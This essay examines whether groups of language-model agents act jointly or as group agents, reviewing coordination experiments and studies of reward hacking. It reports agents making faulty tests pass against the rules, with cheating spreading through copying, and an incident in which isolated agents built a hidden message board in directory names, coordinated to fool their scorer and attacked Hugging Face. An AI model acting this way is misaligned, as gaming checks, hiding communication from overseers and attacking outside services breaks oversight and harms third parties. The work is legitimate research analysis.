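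Velasquez would object that even the best-organised corporation does not originate its actions, because its members always do. Fourie contrasts this with Peter French's view that a company's chain of command and decision rules can turn what individuals do into a decision of the company. When the members are people, Velasquez can attribute the intentions behind the company's acts to them. In a fully automated company, he could attribute them only to the AI agents or to the people who set the company up. On his view, the AI agents, like the company, probably have no literal intentions, and the people may never have considered the decision in question.

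## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

We can observe what groups of AI agents do without first settling whether the agents have literal intentions, but it is hard to tell what explains the behaviour we observe. A pattern in a group's behaviour may be an aggregate effect, like pollution that many people cause without acting together. It may also come from joint action, or from a group agent with its own judgments and aims. Most experiments so far test for aggregate effects, even when researchers describe the results in terms that suggest joint action or a group agent.

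### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure when a set of agents is an integrated collective and not just a collection. The experiments use a guessing game that earlier researchers had used with people. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know one another's numbers or how many agents are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

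Agents that all reason alike get stuck. Suppose ten agents must each guess a whole number so that their guesses add up to 237. If everyone guesses 23, the total is 230, and if everyone guesses 24, it is 240. The group can succeed if seven agents choose 24 and three choose 23, but nobody can tell them which three. People reliably solve the game by settling into complementary roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the instructions explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. All the instructions told the agents to help their group reach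 the number, so, as *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) notes, they knew that a group existed and that their job was to help it. The experiment didn't test whether agents would adopt a group's aim unprompted.

### Information that no agent gives alone

Riedl looks for synergy, meaning information that several sources give only jointly. Suppose two agents each guess high or low, all four combinations are equally likely, and the group's next total depends on them as follows:

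| Agent A | Agent B | Next total |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Too low |
| High | Low | Too high |
| Low | High | Too high |
| Low | Low | Too low |

Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", because the total is too high if exactly one of the two agents guesses high. One agent's guess alone leaves the odds even, but both guesses together determine the result. The pair therefore gives one bit of information that neither agent gives alone, which is synergy. If the two agents always guessed alike, and the next total was too high whenever they guessed high, either guess would be enough to predict it, and the information would be redundant.

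To apply this to the game, Riedl sorts each agent's guesses into high and low, relative to an equal share of the target, and treats the group's error as the state of the whole. The first measure, emergence capacity, is the synergy in what two agents' current guesses reveal about the same two agents' next guesses. The second, the practical criterion, compares the group with its members:

score = (information the group's current error gives about its next error) − (the sum of the information each agent's current guess gives about it).

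A positive score means that the whole gives more information about its own future than the parts give in total when each is counted separately. Redundancy lowers the score. If ten agents moved in step, and the group's error and each agent's guess all fully predicted a one-bit outcome, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9. A third measure, calculated for three agents at a time, is how much information their guesses jointly give about the group's next error, and how much of this goes beyond what the most informative pair gives.

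Short games can produce apparent synergy by accident, so Riedl compares the scores with those from shuffled versions of the same games. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which leaves the totals unchanged but destroys any consistent roles. The other cuts the game into two-round blocks and changes their order, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks up longer sequences of adjustment. The second shuffle also helps to discount groups that only swing between too high and too low, because that pattern remains after the reordering.

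### What the groups did

Riedl found synergy in every condition when the groups were pooled, but the evidence from single groups is weak. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence for synergy on this criterion comes from the pooled tests. On emergence capacity, 37 per cent of the plain groups and 44 per cent of the groups with personas passed, but only 18 per cent of the groups with personas whose agents also had to consider the other agents did.

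The result also depends on the baseline. All ten agents receive the same feedback, so their guesses can move together even if no agent takes the others into account. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels and subtracted the behaviour of a simple agent that keeps halving the range. Only the third condition then showed synergy on the first measure. When Riedl instead removed a straight-line trend from the same data, only the other two conditions did. Riedl regards the first baseline as stricter, but this reversal makes it hard to be confident about which conditions show synergy.

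The conditions differed more clearly on the third measure. In the plain and persona groups, three agents' guesses gave no reliable information about the group's next error, and Riedl describes these groups as uncoordinated. In the third condition the guesses did give reliable information, and the agents also differed from one another more consistently. Riedl concludes that these groups operated as a stable, integrated and goal-directed unit. But the best pair in each trio gave almost all the information on its own, so there was no irreducible three-way structure. Riedl attributes this to agents who can't observe one another all aligning with the same public feedback.

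The apparent coordination did not clearly help, as success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) compares this to human groups, whose collective intelligence also requires both alignment and complementary contributions.

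Riedl's experiment tests for an aggregate effect called synergy, a statistical relation between parts and a whole. Riedl warns that very simple systems can have synergy without sophisticated cognition. The agents' written reasoning offers some evidence of a step towards joint action. For example, one agent rounded its guess down to 8 because others might round up. But the agents had no way to find out what the others intended, so they did not meet Bratman's openness condition.

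The groups also make poor candidates for a group agent. A single agent choosing a total between 0 and 500 could find any target in at most nine rounds by halving the range. Treating the group as that agent therefore leads to wrong predictions whenever the group gets stuck. In Riedl's repeats with three other capable models, between 51 and 75 per cent of groups succeeded, depending on the model and the condition. With a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate never exceeded 14 per cent. Agents built on Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles because 8 had been too low, 9 had been too high and guesses had to be whole numbers. Riedl had to instruct them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

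These models all date from 2024 or 2025. Two other papers use the game for different purposes. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares groups of language models with groups of people and finds the models' play more volatile. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses it as one of six games to study how the information agents receive affects what they do. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the somewhat newer models GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast still had high failure rates on seven of nine related tasks, which required coordination without prior agreement. In one game, telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made them coordinate worse. Stronger models have appeared since, so these failures may not last.

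### Cheating that spreads

Riedl's agents could not see what the others did, but agents in working systems usually can, and they may copy one another. Vaid studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, and agents could stop and report the problem instead. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

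Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the other OpenAI models showed the same tendency. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

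Vaid considers two explanations. One is that agents take the label as permission to cheat. A single sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had no example to copy. The other is that agents learn how to cheat from the record. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats cheated too. Both explanations are probably partly right.

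Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

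### Whether imitation can look like agency

The cheating spread along the links between agents, and each agent's reaction to what it saw explains what it did. By List's test, treating the network as a group agent would therefore add nothing to the explanation. Someone who saw only the totals might still say that the network had decided to cheat, because imitation can lead many agents to behave as if they had a common policy.

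Riedl's synergy measures would help rule out pure copying. If one agent always repeats another's last move, we can predict the copier's next move from the copied agent's move alone, so the information is redundant. But a group of imitators could score highly on a measure of how well the agents' behaviour predicts the group's next state. The stability in Riedl's third condition also came from alignment between pairs. Copying can't explain that result, because those agents couldn't see one another, but we couldn't rule out copying if a group with a shared record got the same score.

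A more direct test is to change what would serve the supposed aim. If one of Vaid's teams were a single agent that wanted its code accepted, it should stop cheating once cheats were no longer accepted. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent, a smaller drop than an agent with that aim should show. Warnings from honest teammates had a larger effect. In teams whose record showed one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

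These experiments, like Riedl's, tested for an aggregate effect. They involved social influence but hardly any joint action, because each agent solved its own copy of the problem. No agent needed a teammate to succeed, and the team did not have to produce a joint result.

### Rules that repair a failing group

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) comes closer to testing group agency by examining how a group can turn its members' reports into a common view it can act on. Han compares two ways to improve a failing group: using a stronger model, or changing the rules for who sees what and which reports count.

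One puzzle has twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards. A card might say that the answer is neither K nor E. Each worker sees a few cards and writes what they imply in a common table, and a final agent uses the table to choose the answer. With three workers and two cards each, the group was right 26 per cent of the time. With four cards each, it was right 96 per cent of the time, and when four workers covered all sixteen cards, it was always right. This arrangement, using a small model, beat a much larger model without such rules by 58 percentage points with the same number of model calls, since even a stronger reasoner can't use clues it doesn't receive.

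Another problem is false agreement, in which several reports repeat the same wrong clue. A vote then counts one mistake several times, and debate does not remove it. A rule that checked each report against the original record gave the small model a 68-point advantage over the large one. False agreement differs from the discursive dilemma, in which each member's judgments are consistent but combining them makes the group's judgments inconsistent. A group agent needs procedures that deal with both problems.

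Han also simulated members who had an incentive to lie. Auditing a tenth of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent, but penalties had no effect if nobody could check the reports. It is unclear whether this applies to language models, because the ones Han tested made no false reports in 2,400 decisions.

Rules become unnecessary when a model can do on its own what they would help it do. Across three other settings, valid rules helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 no more than broken ones did. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed the rules less than DeepSeek V3.2, which still benefited greatly from them. So a group's need for good procedures depends partly on how capable its members are.

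These experiments test whether a group can form reliable representations, which is one requirement for a group agent. The table of clues can determine an answer that no worker could have found alone. But the experimenter supplied the aim and the rules, and in the clue puzzle a single final agent read the table and chose the answer. This arrangement fits Pettit's description of a dictatorship well, since he describes it as one individual with many helpers.

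### The message board

In July 2026, a large group of agents made its own rules. The primary record is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for one another in the directory names of a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

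The agents collaborated mostly to find a general way to fool the program that would score their work. They divided the problem into lines of research, and some agents coordinated the others. One coordinator, PHASEONE[big], took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task but less time left. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents also developed conventions, such as using HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal.

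One episode provides much better evidence of joint action than the controlled experiments do. A team of agents had put a modified file in a shared cache and made one agent, B, responsible for it. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write to the cache. D looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and resumed monitoring the file. D kept to the common plan, adjusted it when B failed to do its part, and gave the others a chance to object. If the agents have intentions in Bratman's functional sense, these look like interlocking intentions with meshing sub-plans.

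Not all of the cooperation was this good. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead, and others ignored holds or overwrote shared work. The agents' motives also varied. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. An agent can take part in a group effort solely because the results would help with its own task.

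Imitation may also explain some of what happened. More than 90 per cent of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, many within hours of a breakthrough. One of them acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued partly because its peers were taking part. Vaid found similar behaviour in controlled conditions. Imitation can't explain the division of labour, however, because agents with different assignments were not copying one another.

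### Whether the board was an agent

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, distinguishes the message board, a piece of software, from "the Board", a social entity that the agents created by using it. The Board lasted while individual agents came and went, and it contained different roles. It also had authority over the agents, in the sense that they treated what came from it as a reason to act. In Grinbaum's main example, an agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task. "We should obey collective," it wrote. It later tried to delay. After another agent pressed it to keep its promise, its reasoning ended with a decision to take part, but METR did not confirm that it did.

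Grinbaum calls this loop self-transcendence because the agents' interactions produce an order that then constrains the same agents as if from outside. The loop is not enough evidence of a group agent, however. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them, and a queue is not an agent. Grinbaum accepts this limit and describes the Board as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

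Above all, the Board lacked a procedure for deciding what it believed or wanted as a whole. The veto came closest to one. In one case, an agent asked the Board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But any single agent could issue a veto, and silence counted as consent, so the outcome depended on who read the message in time. In practice, "the collective" that KAM1196A obeyed was a few agents who wanted the experiment done.

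The agents shared a false belief that guided several days of combined effort. They thought the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Pettit treats the capacity to get things wrong as a sign that a system has representations. Here, though, we can attribute the mistake to the individual agents, who had read a paper describing such a check and passed the idea on to newcomers. No rule of the board made the belief an official group view that dissenting agents had to defer to.

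The incident did not last long enough to test whether the Board could continue without its leaders. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. The evidence is also limited because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and because an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused it to act.

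Grinbaum is mainly concerned with a further risk, which is that people retell the messages as a story with a single protagonist because 70,000 are too many to read. Within days, journalists were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind". Grinbaum compares this to the ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon and so become a group bound to one plan. The logs contain no such oath. The first message on the main board was a request for ideas about a bug, and by then other agents had been using a different board for about five hours.
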